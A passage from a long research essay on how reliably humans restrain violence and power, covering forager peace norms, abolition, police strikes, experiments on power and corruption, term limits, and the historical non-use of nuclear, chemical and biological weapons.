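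Other commentators, including Julien Lie-Panis and Jean-Baptiste André, thought Glowacki had underestimated the fear of losing one's reputation. Glowacki agreed that reputation matters, but said the East African herders he worked with worried more that others would stop giving them livestock. Sarah Mathew and Matthew Zefferman asked why groups need norms for peace when they could drop the norms that reward war. Glowacki answered that people can benefit from a raid even when no norm rewards it.

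Anne Pisor and her colleagues pointed out that Glowacki defines peace as harmony that does not depend on threats, yet includes the effects of colonial governments, which relied heavily on threats. Glowacki accepted their suggestion to distinguish peace that groups make themselves from pacification imposed from outside. The distinction matters for judging how reliable restraint is, because a group that stopped raiding only from fear of a government may start again when the government leaves.

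Several commentators also put the origin of peace much earlier than Glowacki, who dates it to about 100,000 years ago. Even his date allows about 4,000 generations in which selection could have favoured people who follow norms. In *Evolution, culture, and the possibility of peace* (2024), Roy Baumeister and Brad Bushman argue that human nature evolved to use culture. If so, learning to obey rules is as much a part of human nature as the wish to raid, and culture does more than hold nature back.

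### Trade, marriage and self-control

Trade should give states more to lose from war, and it can restrain small groups in the same way. Glowacki cites an ethnographer who thought that peace in the Solomon Islands lasted as long as each side badly wanted what the other offered. Among the Arbore, young men sold guns and bullets to buy mobile phones and pay for calls. But groups often keep trading while they fight, and trade may not reduce the desire for revenge or glory.

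Monogamous marriage may restrain violence by leaving fewer men unmarried and with little to lose. In *The puzzle of monogamous marriage* (2012), the anthropologists Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson asked why monogamy spread when about 85 per cent of the societies anthropologists have described allow men several wives. The rich men who could afford more wives usually had the power to block such a rule. Henrich and his colleagues argue that societies with monogamous norms had fewer unmarried men, less crime and more investment in children, and so competed better with other societies.

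Henrich and his colleagues imagine a village of 20 men and 20 women. Twelve men marry. Five of them take a second wife, two of those a third, and one of those a fourth, which accounts for all 20 women. Seven of the twelve husbands have only one wife, yet eight men, or 40 per cent, can never marry. Such men have little to lose and may take great risks to gain status or money. In support, the researchers cite a study of China, where a rise of 0.01 in the ratio of men to women went with about 3 per cent more violent and property crime.

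The argument has weak points. A 2014 review by the anthropologist Ryan Schacht and his colleagues found that studies disagree about whether a surplus of men makes a society more violent. In 2025 Hampton Gaddy, Rebecca Sear and Laura Fortunato showed that widespread polygyny need not leave many men single. In a growing population each generation is larger than the last, so if men marry younger women, there are more women than men looking to marry. Monogamy probably still changes some young men's incentives, but by less than the village example suggests.

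The German sociologist Norbert Elias thought that restraint could become a habit. In *The Civilizing Process* (1939) he argued that as kings took control of force in Europe, nobles had to win favour at court through good manners instead of fighting. People came to depend on a growing number of others, so they had to think ahead and control their tempers. Parents taught their children to do the same until it felt natural. On this account, changed incentives gradually changed what people wanted to do, or at least how readily they acted on an impulse.

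Some of the history fits Elias's account. Eisner, in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, reports that killings by the elite fell more than killings by others, and that fights between men in public became rarer. But the age and sex of violent offenders hardly changed over several centuries, which suggests that the conditions around young men changed more than young men did. Elias's emphasis on royal courts is harder to defend, because Eisner (2001), in *Modernization, Self-Control and Lethal Violence*, found that the decline in killings began in England and the Netherlands, neither of which had an absolute monarchy like the one in France.

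Eisner tested the role of self-control more directly in *From swords to words* (2015). He found that indicators of how hard societies worked to promote civility, self-discipline and long-term thinking were strongly associated with changes in homicide over six centuries. The result supports Elias, but nobody measured the self-control of medieval people, and any two things that change steadily for centuries will be correlated. Habits of self-control can also weaken while the state stays strong. *Modernity Strikes Back?* (Eisner, 2008) examines the rise in interpersonal violence between 1960 and 1990, when western governments had more police and schools than ever.

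### Whether culture changes what people want

Some people restrain themselves even when they face no penalty for breaking a rule. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports online experiments with 14,034 English speakers. In the basic experiments, people lost money by following an arbitrary rule, nobody could identify them, and breaking the rule hurt no one. Between 55 and 70 per cent followed it anyway, and the rest broke it. Some of those who followed it may have wanted to please the experimenters, and the stakes were small.

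In a study published in *Science* in 2010, Henrich and his team looked for cultural differences in such motives across 15 societies that included foragers, herders, farmers and wage earners. In one game, a player received about a day's local wages and decided how much to give an anonymous person from the same community, who had no say. People gave more in societies that bought more of their food instead of producing it. Members of a world religion, such as Islam or Christianity, also gave more, though not in every game. The team's model predicted that a person with a world religion in a fully market-based society would give roughly 23 percentage points more of the money than a person with a local religion in a society that bought no food. In larger communities, people were more willing to pay to punish unfair players.

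Henrich and his colleagues argue that norms for dealing fairly with strangers evolved along with markets and religions, and helped societies grow. The cause could run the other way, because fair-minded communities may find it easier to trade. Either way, nobody could punish the givers in this game, so whatever made some give more than others was something they brought to it. That makes it hard to argue that culture works only by changing payoffs.

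This kind of restraint seems to be surviving modern life. In 2022 Mingliang Yuan and his colleagues pooled 511 American experiments from 1956 to 2017, with more than 63,000 participants. The experiments used games that set each player's own gain against the group's. Cooperation between strangers rose slightly over those six decades, although Americans became less likely to say that most people can be trusted. Most participants were students playing for small sums, and many still chose the selfish option.

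### The abolition of slavery

The abolition of slavery is perhaps the largest case of people giving up a profitable power over others. Slavery was legal in most of the world in the eighteenth century, and slaveholding societies ranged from the foragers of the Northwest Coast to the Roman Empire. Today no state recognises a right to own another person.

Abolition took both a change in what people wanted and a great deal of force. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of its colonies in 1833. It paid the owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of a year's government spending, and the enslaved people nothing. The Royal Navy spent about sixty years intercepting slave ships. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign against the trade cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income each year from 1807 to 1867. The historian Eric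 Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. Later work, especially by Seymour Drescher, found that the trade was still highly profitable when Parliament banned it. If Drescher is right, abolition was an act of self-restraint, though campaigners and rebellions by enslaved people had to push Parliament into it. In the United States, ending slavery took a war that killed at least 620,000 soldiers.

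The restraint on slavery is also incomplete. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021 and another 22 million in forced marriages. Critics object to counting all of these as slavery and to the surveys behind the numbers. Powerful states have also brought forced labour back. Nazi Germany used more than ten million forced workers, three generations after the last slaveholding states in the Americas had begun to dismantle slavery. When the Islamic State group seized part of northern Iraq in 2014, it enslaved thousands of Yazidi women and children and published rules for buying and selling them. Almost everyone condemned slavery by then, but that didn't protect people from an armed group that rejected this view.

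### When enforcement stops

Montreal's police went on strike on 7 October 1969. Pinker, then a teenager in the city, later wrote that what followed ended his belief in anarchism. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot (Montreal's Night of Terror)*, 3,800 officers walked out, and the day was mostly peaceful despite seven bank robberies and more than 450 break-ins. In the evening, taxi drivers angry about a rival firm's monopoly at the airport attacked its garage. Bikers, students and separatists joined them, forming a crowd of up to 800. A provincial police officer died when shooting broke out there. The crowd moved on to the city centre, and others began to loot. The provincial government called in the army and passed a law ordering the police back to work from midnight.

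The crowd at the garage was about one in 3,000 of Montreal's roughly 2.5 million people. Time's *City Without Cops* reported that a fairly small group did most of the damage, that less committed people joined only when the looting began, and that ordinary citizens mostly amused themselves by running red lights. The strike therefore supports the view that most people did not need police to keep them from robbing banks that day, but that a few people who do can be enough to throw a city into chaos. But Montreal was already suffering from terrorist bombings and gang violence, and a strike of some sixteen hours could not show how long the majority would have kept from serious crime.

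Brazil has had many more police strikes. Cardoso and Resende (2018) studied 3,597 municipalities and found that strikes raised the homicide rate by 16 per cent on average. Mancha (2022), in *When the State steps down*, used daily data and found a rise of 45 per cent. He notes that the earlier study's monthly figures dilute the effect of strikes, which usually last less than a week. In the state of Ceará, a strike in early 2020 cut the number of police and soldiers on the streets by about half. Aziani (2022), in *What happens when the police go on strike?*, estimates that homicides rose by 110 to 250 per cent. This implies that normal policing had been preventing about half to seven-tenths of the killings that would otherwise have happened.

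That is a share of killings, not of people. Ceará has nearly 9 million inhabitants, so even 1,000 killers would have been only one in 9,000. Suspected gang members made up about 70 per cent of the extra deaths in the districts of Fortaleza, the state capital, that gangs were fighting over. Mancha explains that each gang expected to lose less by attacking while the police were away and could not trust its rival to hold back. Police strikes may have less effect where organised violence is less common. Aziani cites a study of strikes in eleven American cities that found no effect on property crime.

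A state that collapses for years tests restraint more severely. When Siad Barre's government fell in Somalia in January 1991, clan militias took over much of the south. Human rights groups estimated that fighting in Mogadishu killed about 14,000 people between November 1991 and early 1992, and looting of food supplies worsened a famine that killed more than 200,000. In the north-west, which declared independence as Somaliland, clan elders met at Borama for several months in 1993, agreed on how to settle killings and share power, and helped persuade militias to disarm. The elders were the leaders and mediators that Glowacki's account requires. Many historians think they had kept more authority in the north-west because British colonial rule there had been lighter than Italian rule in the south. The agreement alone did not prevent another civil war in Somaliland between 1994 and 1996.

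In Rwanda's 1994 genocide, the same kind of authority that keeps most young men from raiding ordered them to kill. Soldiers, militias and local officials organised the killing, and Hutus who refused to take part risked fines, beatings or death. In about 100 days, killers murdered at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi and many of them the killers' neighbours. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part, including 14 to 17 per cent of adult Hutu men. He interviewed 210 convicted killers and found that pressure from other Hutus and fear during the civil war drove more of them than long-standing hatred. More than four-fifths of adult Hutu men did not take part, but their restraint did not prevent the genocide.

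### Which restraints lasted

Some restraints have lasted with little or no enforcement. In England, killing a man in a duel had long been murder in law, but juries seldom convicted gentlemen who had fought fairly. Duelling had almost disappeared by the 1850s, mainly, it seems, because it had come to look ridiculous, so a man could refuse a challenge without losing his honour.

Foot-binding in China ended even faster. Families had broken and bound their daughters' feet for centuries because men would not marry women with natural feet. Reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In one rural county south of Beijing, 99 per cent of girls had bound feet in 1889 and none did in 1919. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argues that the custom collapsed because no family wanted it for its own sake, so families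 needed only the assurance that others would stop too.

Raiding and slavery are harder to give up for good, because anyone who resumes them can profit while everyone else abstains. Waorani men killed members of the Taromenane, a related people who avoid outsiders, in 2003 and 2013, decades after most Waorani had stopped raiding. Labour inspectors still find people in forced labour in countries that abolished slavery in the nineteenth century.

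## What holding power does to self-restraint

Neighbours can shame a raider or hand him over to the people he attacked. Few people can do that to a ruler, so the ruler's own restraint matters much more. The historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that "power tends to corrupt". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, proposed an evolutionary reason in his 2008 essay *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He suggested that would-be rulers start out believing they are morally better than the corrupt people in charge, then become corrupt themselves because ancestors who did the same left descendants.

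### Sincere promises, later broken

A man in a prehistoric band who wants to replace its leader will win no followers by announcing that he wants more wives and a larger share of the meat for his children. He could lie, but some listeners might notice. If he honestly believes he will be fair, he has no lie to hide. If he then comes to feel, once in charge, that he deserves extra wives and meat, he gets both the followers and more children. Selection could therefore favour people who mean their promises and later break them, without anyone planning it. Good intentions before gaining power would then be poor evidence of how someone will use it.

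For this to work, exploiting a high position must have paid even after allowing for the risk of being stopped. Suppose an exploitative leader goes on to have a fraction b more children than a fair one, unless the band kills or expels him, which happens with probability d and leaves him with no more. Exploitation pays only if

(1 − d)(1 + b) > 1, which means d < b/(1 + b)

If exploiting others gives someone 50% more children, that advantage disappears once the band gets rid of more than a third of exploiters. Foragers did kill or abandon some would-be dominators, but nobody knows what share. The despots Betzig studied did have more children through exploitation, but they lived in states, not in foraging bands. Yudkowsky formed the idea that evolution favored exploitation before he learned how egalitarian many foraging bands are, and he accepts that it needs restating to fit them.

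Another difficulty is that if sincere leaders kept turning into exploiters for thousands of generations, their followers should have learned to discount sincerity. Sincerity would then have stopped helping challengers much.

The argument would be wrong if people who received power by chance behaved as well as before, or if their earlier intentions reliably predicted who would abuse it. But finding that power makes people behave worse would not prove the argument right, because ordinary selfish people also take more when taking becomes easier, even without a special adaptation.

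### Corruption, revelation and selection

Powerful people may behave badly because power changes them (corruption), because it lets them do what they already wanted to do (revelation), or because people who behave badly are more likely to seek and win power (selection). News reports of misconduct look the same in all three cases, but experimenters can distinguish the causes by giving power to people at random and measuring their character beforehand.

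| Cause | What happens when power goes to people at random | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Conduct worsens, even among people who behaved well before | Outside limits |
| Revelation | Conduct worsens mainly among people with certain traits | Screening for those traits if they are visible, and outside limits if not |
| Selection | Conduct does not change | Choosing leaders differently |

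### Does power loosen inhibition?

Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published the main psychological theory in 2003. They argued that power brings rewards and freedom, so powerful people focus on what they could gain, feel good and act on impulse. Powerless people face threats and punishment, so they are watchful and hold back. The theory predicts that powerful people will more often behave in socially inappropriate ways.

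A meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), pooled 1,712 results from 269,534 participants and found the theory well supported. Power affected behaviour mostly through emotion, and it encouraged boldness more than powerlessness encouraged caution. In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Sabey says that powerful people are more likely to help others and speak up, but also to be aggressive and take risks. He compares power to caffeine, which enhances "what would normally be there", suggesting that power reveals character more than it corrupts it.

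Many experiments on power lack a neutral comparison group. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, examined 399 studies and found that 257 compared powerful people only with powerless ones. If the powerless participants were unusually cautious and the powerful ones behaved like anybody else, power did not reduce restraint. Yet in more than half of these studies, the researchers attributed the difference to high power.

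Actual power can also make people more careful. Wei and Jiao (2024), in *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, pooled 245 samples and found that holding power reduces inhibition by making people feel powerful, but also increases it directly. A manager who can dismiss people may feel bold and still worry about the consequences.

The evidence on moral conduct is mixed. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples and found that power was associated with more unethical behaviour and status with less, which fits the distinction between dominance and prestige. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) found that power increased helping more than status did. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, found no significant overall effect in 106 results from 14,871 people. Participants made to feel powerful were 0.75 standard deviations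 more helpful than the rest when other people could see what they did, and 0.37 less helpful when nobody could, though the second difference was not quite statistically significant.

This is tentative evidence for outside limits. Only ten results come from the visible condition, and four of those come from a thesis and an article whose samples have the same sizes and the same shares of women, so the analysis may have counted two experiments twice.

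### The replication record

Many of these studies used priming instead of giving participants power. Participants recalled a time when they had power, or read words related to it, and then did an apparently unrelated task. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 close replications of priming experiments of all kinds. Twelve of the 18 that involved an original author succeeded, but none of the 52 by independent teams did, and the average effect in those 52 was almost exactly zero.

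Findings from power priming have also been hard to replicate. In a well-known 2006 experiment, people who recalled having power were more likely to draw a letter E on their foreheads so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to everyone else, as if they had forgotten other people's point of view. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* records that a large replication project found no such effect. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) reports an overall odds ratio of 0.85, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.33, which is compatible with no effect or a modest one in either direction. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports that three studies with analyses fixed in advance found no overall sign that feeling powerful makes people care less about their reputation.

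Other findings have also weakened on repeated testing. In *When those who know do share*, powerful participants kept more useful information from their group, but the effect size fell from 0.24 in the first experiment to 0.14 in the second and 0.09 in the third. A related claim, that upper-class people behave less ethically, became famous through observations of expensive cars cutting off other drivers and pedestrians. *Social status and unethical behavior* reports two larger replications of those observations that found no such link.

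Some power researchers have defended priming. In *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, Lammers, Dubois and colleagues ran four experiments in which the effect weakened or reversed when participants found it hard to remember having power. This might explain why priming sometimes fails, but it also suggests that remembering power is a poor substitute for holding it, since a head of government doesn't have to recall a time when people obeyed.

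### Leaders who could take real money

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) gave people real power over other people's earnings. In their first experiment, 478 business students in Switzerland played anonymously in the same room as their partners, and the researchers randomly made 162 of them leaders. A leader could keep the default split, give up 10 points so that followers gained 20, or take 50 extra points while followers lost 60 in total. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option of taking 150 points while followers lost 180.

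With one follower and three options, 39 per cent of leaders took money in a way that shrank the total. The share was 61 per cent with three followers, 59 per cent with a fourth option, and 78 per cent with both. If extra power made nobody more generous, out of 100 leaders 39 would take the money with or without the extra power, another 39 would take it only with the extra power, and 22 would refuse in both cases.

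The experiment changed more than power, however. The three followers shared a 60-point loss, so each lost only 20, and the fourth option tripled the prize. Leaders may have taken the money because doing so seemed less cruel and the prize was larger. This is little reassurance about real rulers, who can also spread the losses they cause over many people.

The second experiment had 168 leaders, who each made 15 decisions. Beforehand, about 97 per cent of participants said a responsible leader should choose one of the options that did not hurt the followers. The researchers told everyone this result. After five decisions they gave 72 randomly chosen leaders two more followers, and after ten decisions the option to take 150 points. Among leaders who had not endorsed taking money, 47 per cent of those without extra power took none in the last ten decisions, compared with 19 per cent of those with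 it. Each ordinary selfish choice earned a leader only about a dollar.

Leaders' scores on a personality test for honesty predicted how they behaved at the start, but high scores did not protect them from the effect of extra power. This is some evidence against the view that power only reveals existing character. Extra power worsened the conduct of leaders with both high and low testosterone, but the effect was more than twice as strong in those with high levels. The testosterone result comes from one modest sample and needs replication. Neither experiment can show whether leaders' wishes changed or whether they just had a better opportunity to act on existing ones, so Yudkowsky's evolved switch remains unproven.

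### Who seeks office, and what it does to them

When an election is nearly tied, who wins is close to random. A 2014 study by Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig compared the wealth that winners and runners-up in Indian elections had to declare. Winners' wealth grew 3 to 5 percentage points faster a year, and the gap came from those who became ministers. The pattern was similar in very close races. Both groups had wanted office, so the desire for it cannot explain the gap.

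Positions of power also attract certain kinds of people, but which kinds depends on the institutions. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked students in India to roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Students who seemed to cheat were more likely to want government jobs. When Sebastian Barfort and his colleagues ran a similar test in Denmark, where corruption is rare, honest students were more interested in public service. Followers sometimes choose well too. Across the seven studies in *Self-Control Signals and Affords Power* (Wu, Smallman and Smith, 2024), people gave more power to those who showed high self-control, though people who look disciplined are not necessarily fair.

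### Rulers who left and rulers who stayed

George Washington gave up command of his army in 1783 and the American presidency in 1797, when he could probably have kept either. He still held 123 people in slavery when he died in 1799, and his will delayed their freedom until after his wife's death. His case shows that a person can give up one kind of power and keep using another.

George Washington's two-term example became a custom that lasted until 1940, partly because others enforced it. Ulysses Grant failed to win his party's nomination for a third term in 1880, and voters rejected Theodore Roosevelt's attempt in 1912. Franklin Roosevelt then won third and fourth terms, and the limit became part of the Constitution in 1951.

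Written term limits are not dependable either. Mila Versteeg and her colleagues studied presidents around the world since 2000 and found that about a third of those who reached the end of their permitted time tried to stay. About a third of those attempts failed, so roughly 22 in every 100 of these presidents overstayed.

The events of 2025 fit this pattern. Ghana's president left in January after two terms. In May, Togo's leader, Faure Gnassingbé, moved from a presidency with a term limit to a new top post without one. In July, El Salvador's legislature, controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party, abolished the limit on presidential re-election. Most leaders who overstay use the law in this way instead of openly defying it, and using the law is easier when the legislature and the courts already support them.

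Limits on executives make a difference where they are enforced. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found from audits of randomly selected Brazilian towns that mayors who could run again stole 27 per cent less than mayors in their final term. Term limits therefore have a drawback, because a leader who cannot be re-elected has less to fear from voters. Barbara Harff's 2003 study of 126 civil wars and regime collapses found that genocide or political mass murder was about three and a half times as likely under autocracies as under democracies. Autocracies differ from democracies in many other ways, so limits on the ruler may not explain the whole gap.

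Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied how economic growth changed after national leaders died in office from natural causes or accidents. Growth often changed markedly after an autocrat died, but not after a democratic leader did. So a leader's quality matters most in countries that limit the leader's power least, and those are usually the countries where the public has the least say in choosing the leader.

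### Better leaders or tighter limits

Holding power itself has the best support as a cause, because it made a difference both when experimenters assigned power at random and when nearly tied elections did. Character changes the size of the effect, and corrupt offices attract dishonest people, so choosing leaders better would help, but probably not enough. Suppose Bendahan's leaders were screened by dismissing all 39 in every 100 who took money when they had little power. Of the 61 who remained, 39 would still take it when they had more. Perfect screening on past conduct would therefore cut the share of exploiters only from 78 to 64 per cent.

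Outside limits work even on leaders whose faults nobody detected in advance, and by making abuse less rewarding they may also deter people who want office in order to abuse it. But other people have to enforce these limits. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Some lawmakers climbed the fence to get in, and the soldiers did not open fire. Within about two and a half hours of the declaration, 190 lawmakers had met and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

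## How far dangerous technologies have been restrained

South Korea's lawmakers had a few hours to overrule their president, while an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's approval. A land-based missile then takes about half an hour to reach another continent. Yet no leader has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This is the best single piece of evidence against step 4, the prediction that people will not reliably restrain their use of new power. Its strength depends on whether the leaders who held back had anything to gain from a nuclear strike, and on what stopped them.

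The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which someone might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but left it alone because of harms that would mostly fall on other people. This excludes a government that holds back only because it fears retaliation. For each technology, it therefore helps to ask whether there was anything to gain, who held back, why, and whether the restraint lasted.

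### Nuclear weapons in war

The United States had its best opportunity to use nuclear weapons in the first years after 1945. It was the only nuclear power until August 1949, and the Soviet Union could do little damage to American cities until the mid-1950s. In the winter of 1950, Chinese troops drove American-led forces back down the Korean peninsula. Truman told reporters that using the atomic bomb was under active consideration, but he never ordered it. His military advisers doubted that Korea offered good targets, and they wanted to keep a small stockpile for a war in Europe, so he may have given up little by not using it.

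The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that such calculations cannot fully explain why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945. She describes a taboo that developed gradually, as officials came to find the weapons abhorrent and their successors hardly considered using them. In 1955 President Eisenhower could still say publicly that he saw no reason not to use them "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". In 1968, when General William Westmoreland began planning for their possible use in Vietnam, President Johnson ordered him to stop.

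Before the Gulf War of 1991, Colin Powell, the top American military officer, had his staff work out what nuclear weapons could do to Iraqi troops in the desert. Powell later wrote that the results unnerved him and that he had the paper destroyed. His staff had also found that seriously damaging one armoured division would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. It is hard to say how much of his reluctance was moral and how much came from the weapons' limited military effect.

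Officials also expected to lose allied support if they used nuclear weapons. Schwartz (2024) quotes a passage about a first strike on the Soviet Union from NSC-68, an American planning paper of 1950. The planners expected Americans to support their government, but thought many would doubt that the war was just, and that a larger share of Western Europeans would doubt it. A leader who refrains for this reason gives up a military gain to avoid a political loss, and will refrain only as long as the allies would object.

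### The taboo and the surveys

If ordinary citizens shared the taboo against using nuclear weapons, leaders would have to fear the reaction of voters as well as allies. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested this with a survey experiment in *Atomic Aversion*. They asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a remote site in Syria, which the president could attack with either conventional or nuclear missiles. About one person in five preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. They concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and mostly cares about which weapon is more likely to work.

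Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) used a scenario closer to the decision Truman faced in 1945. Iran has attacked an American warship, and an invasion to end the war would kill another 20,000 American soldiers. The president could instead bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. Some participants read that a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 civilians, some that it would kill 2 million, and some that a conventional strike would kill 100,000.

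Americans' answers about bombing Iran in a hypothetical war depended on the question. According to War on the Rocks, more people preferred bombing to invasion when the bombing would kill 100,000 civilians, whether or not the bombs were nuclear. Invasion was more popular only when the bombing would kill 2 million. But in every version, at least 59 per cent said they would support a president who had chosen to bomb. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that the most shocking result was the 60 per cent who would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians. He described Americans' support for sparing civilians as "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

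Critics doubt that questionnaires can measure a taboo. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios are fictitious and have no real political stakes. They ran an experiment before the 2016 presidential election using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths* argues more broadly that this research is theoretically flawed, in ways that limit what anyone can learn from it about past or future non-use. Survey participants also make only hypothetical choices, whereas Tannenwald's evidence concerns officials involved in real decisions, who have spent years thinking about what the weapons do.

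So the surveys do not refute her account of why officials held back, but they do suggest that voters would be a weak check on a president who wanted to use the bomb in a war that was costing American lives. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of experiments, begun in 2019, that varied the same Iranian scenario. It found no general human approach to nuclear weapons, since much depended on the context, the individual and how people reasoned. It warns against assuming that leaders will avoid nuclear weapons in a deep crisis. The result counts against both a universal revulsion at the bomb and a universal urge to use it.

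### Near-launches

Some of the restraint since 1945 came from people far below the head of government. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. By one crew member's account, the exhausted captain ordered his men to ready a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, persuaded him not to fire it. Historians disagree about how close the submarine came to firing, because the story rests mainly on that account.

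On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have waited. But if he had reported an attack, they would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Neither Petrov nor his superiors were resisting a temptation, since they had nothing to gain from a nuclear war. A leader's good character gives little protection against launching by mistake.

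### The spread of the bomb

Fewer states have nuclear weapons than people once expected. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy said he feared there might be 10 by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. By most counts about 30 states have at least explored building the bomb. South Africa made six and dismantled them all by 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory, though they had never been able to launch them independently.

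The main gain from building nuclear weapons would have been security, which outsiders often provided in other ways. The United States promised to defend its allies, and when South Korea and Taiwan began secret weapons programmes anyway, it pressed them to stop. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 added inspections, so a government could renounce nuclear weapons with some confidence that its neighbours were doing the same. Force also helped limit their spread. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

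Restraint in acquiring nuclear weapons has lasted for decades, but much of it depends on American promises. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute in Seoul, about three-quarters of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons in return for assurances about its borders from Russia, Britain and the United States, and Russia seized Crimea twenty years later.

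The existing nuclear powers have also limited their arsenals. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025, mostly through American and Russian cuts after the Cold War. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. China, which never joined such a treaty, had about 600 warheads in 2025 and was adding roughly 100 a year. From 1999 to 2025 only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon, but in October 2025 Trump told the Pentagon to resume testing on an equal basis with other countries.

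### Poison gas

Restraint on chemical weapons failed when their users expected to go unpunished. In 1899 the European powers agreed not to fire shells whose only purpose was to spread poison gas. On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the French lines. This kept to the letter of the agreement, which covered only shells. Both sides were soon using gas, and it killed about 90,000 soldiers by 1918. That was only around 1 per cent of military deaths, because armies quickly issued masks.

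The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but let states keep them. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China. Yet the European armies of the Second World War, which had huge stocks, did not use them against each other. Germany had a new nerve agent, tabun, that the Allies knew nothing about, but a German expert wrongly told Hitler that the Allies probably had it too. In July 1944 Churchill asked his staff to study a gas attack on German cities, and wrote that it was "absurd to consider morality on this topic". His commanders advised against it because gas would not be decisive and Germany would reply in kind.

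Morality explains little of the restraint in using gas on the battlefields of the Second World War. The German government that held back from using gas in battle murdered more than two million people with it in extermination camps. Those prisoners, like the Ethiopian and Chinese soldiers who were gassed, had no gas to use in reply and little protection against it. After the war, Iraq likewise used gas against Iranian troops, and in March 1988 it killed several thousand Kurdish civilians with gas in the town of Halabja.

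The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans possession of chemical weapons and provides for inspections. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to strike, and it handed over about 1,300 tonnes. In April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. Nearly every state has given up poison gas under the treaty, which is a great achievement, but Syria's government still used it when fighting for its survival against people who had none.

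### Germ weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it. He gave up very little, because the weapons acted slowly and spread unpredictably, other countries could copy them cheaply, and Nixon told his speechwriter that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the weapons but did not provide for inspectors.

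The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. From about 1973 it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and many Western scientists believed them. The truth came out mostly through defectors, and President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

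AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives Soviet germ research as the best example of a government doing something widely condemned because it could keep it secret. Gas attacks and nuclear tests leave evidence that outsiders can find, but a laboratory growing anthrax for a weapon looks much like one growing it for a vaccine. States have tried since the 1990s to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention but have not agreed on how.

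Small groups can also reject a ban that nearly every state accepts. In March 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. It had tried botulinum toxin and anthrax first, and those attacks failed only because its members lacked skill.

### Biologists who stopped to think

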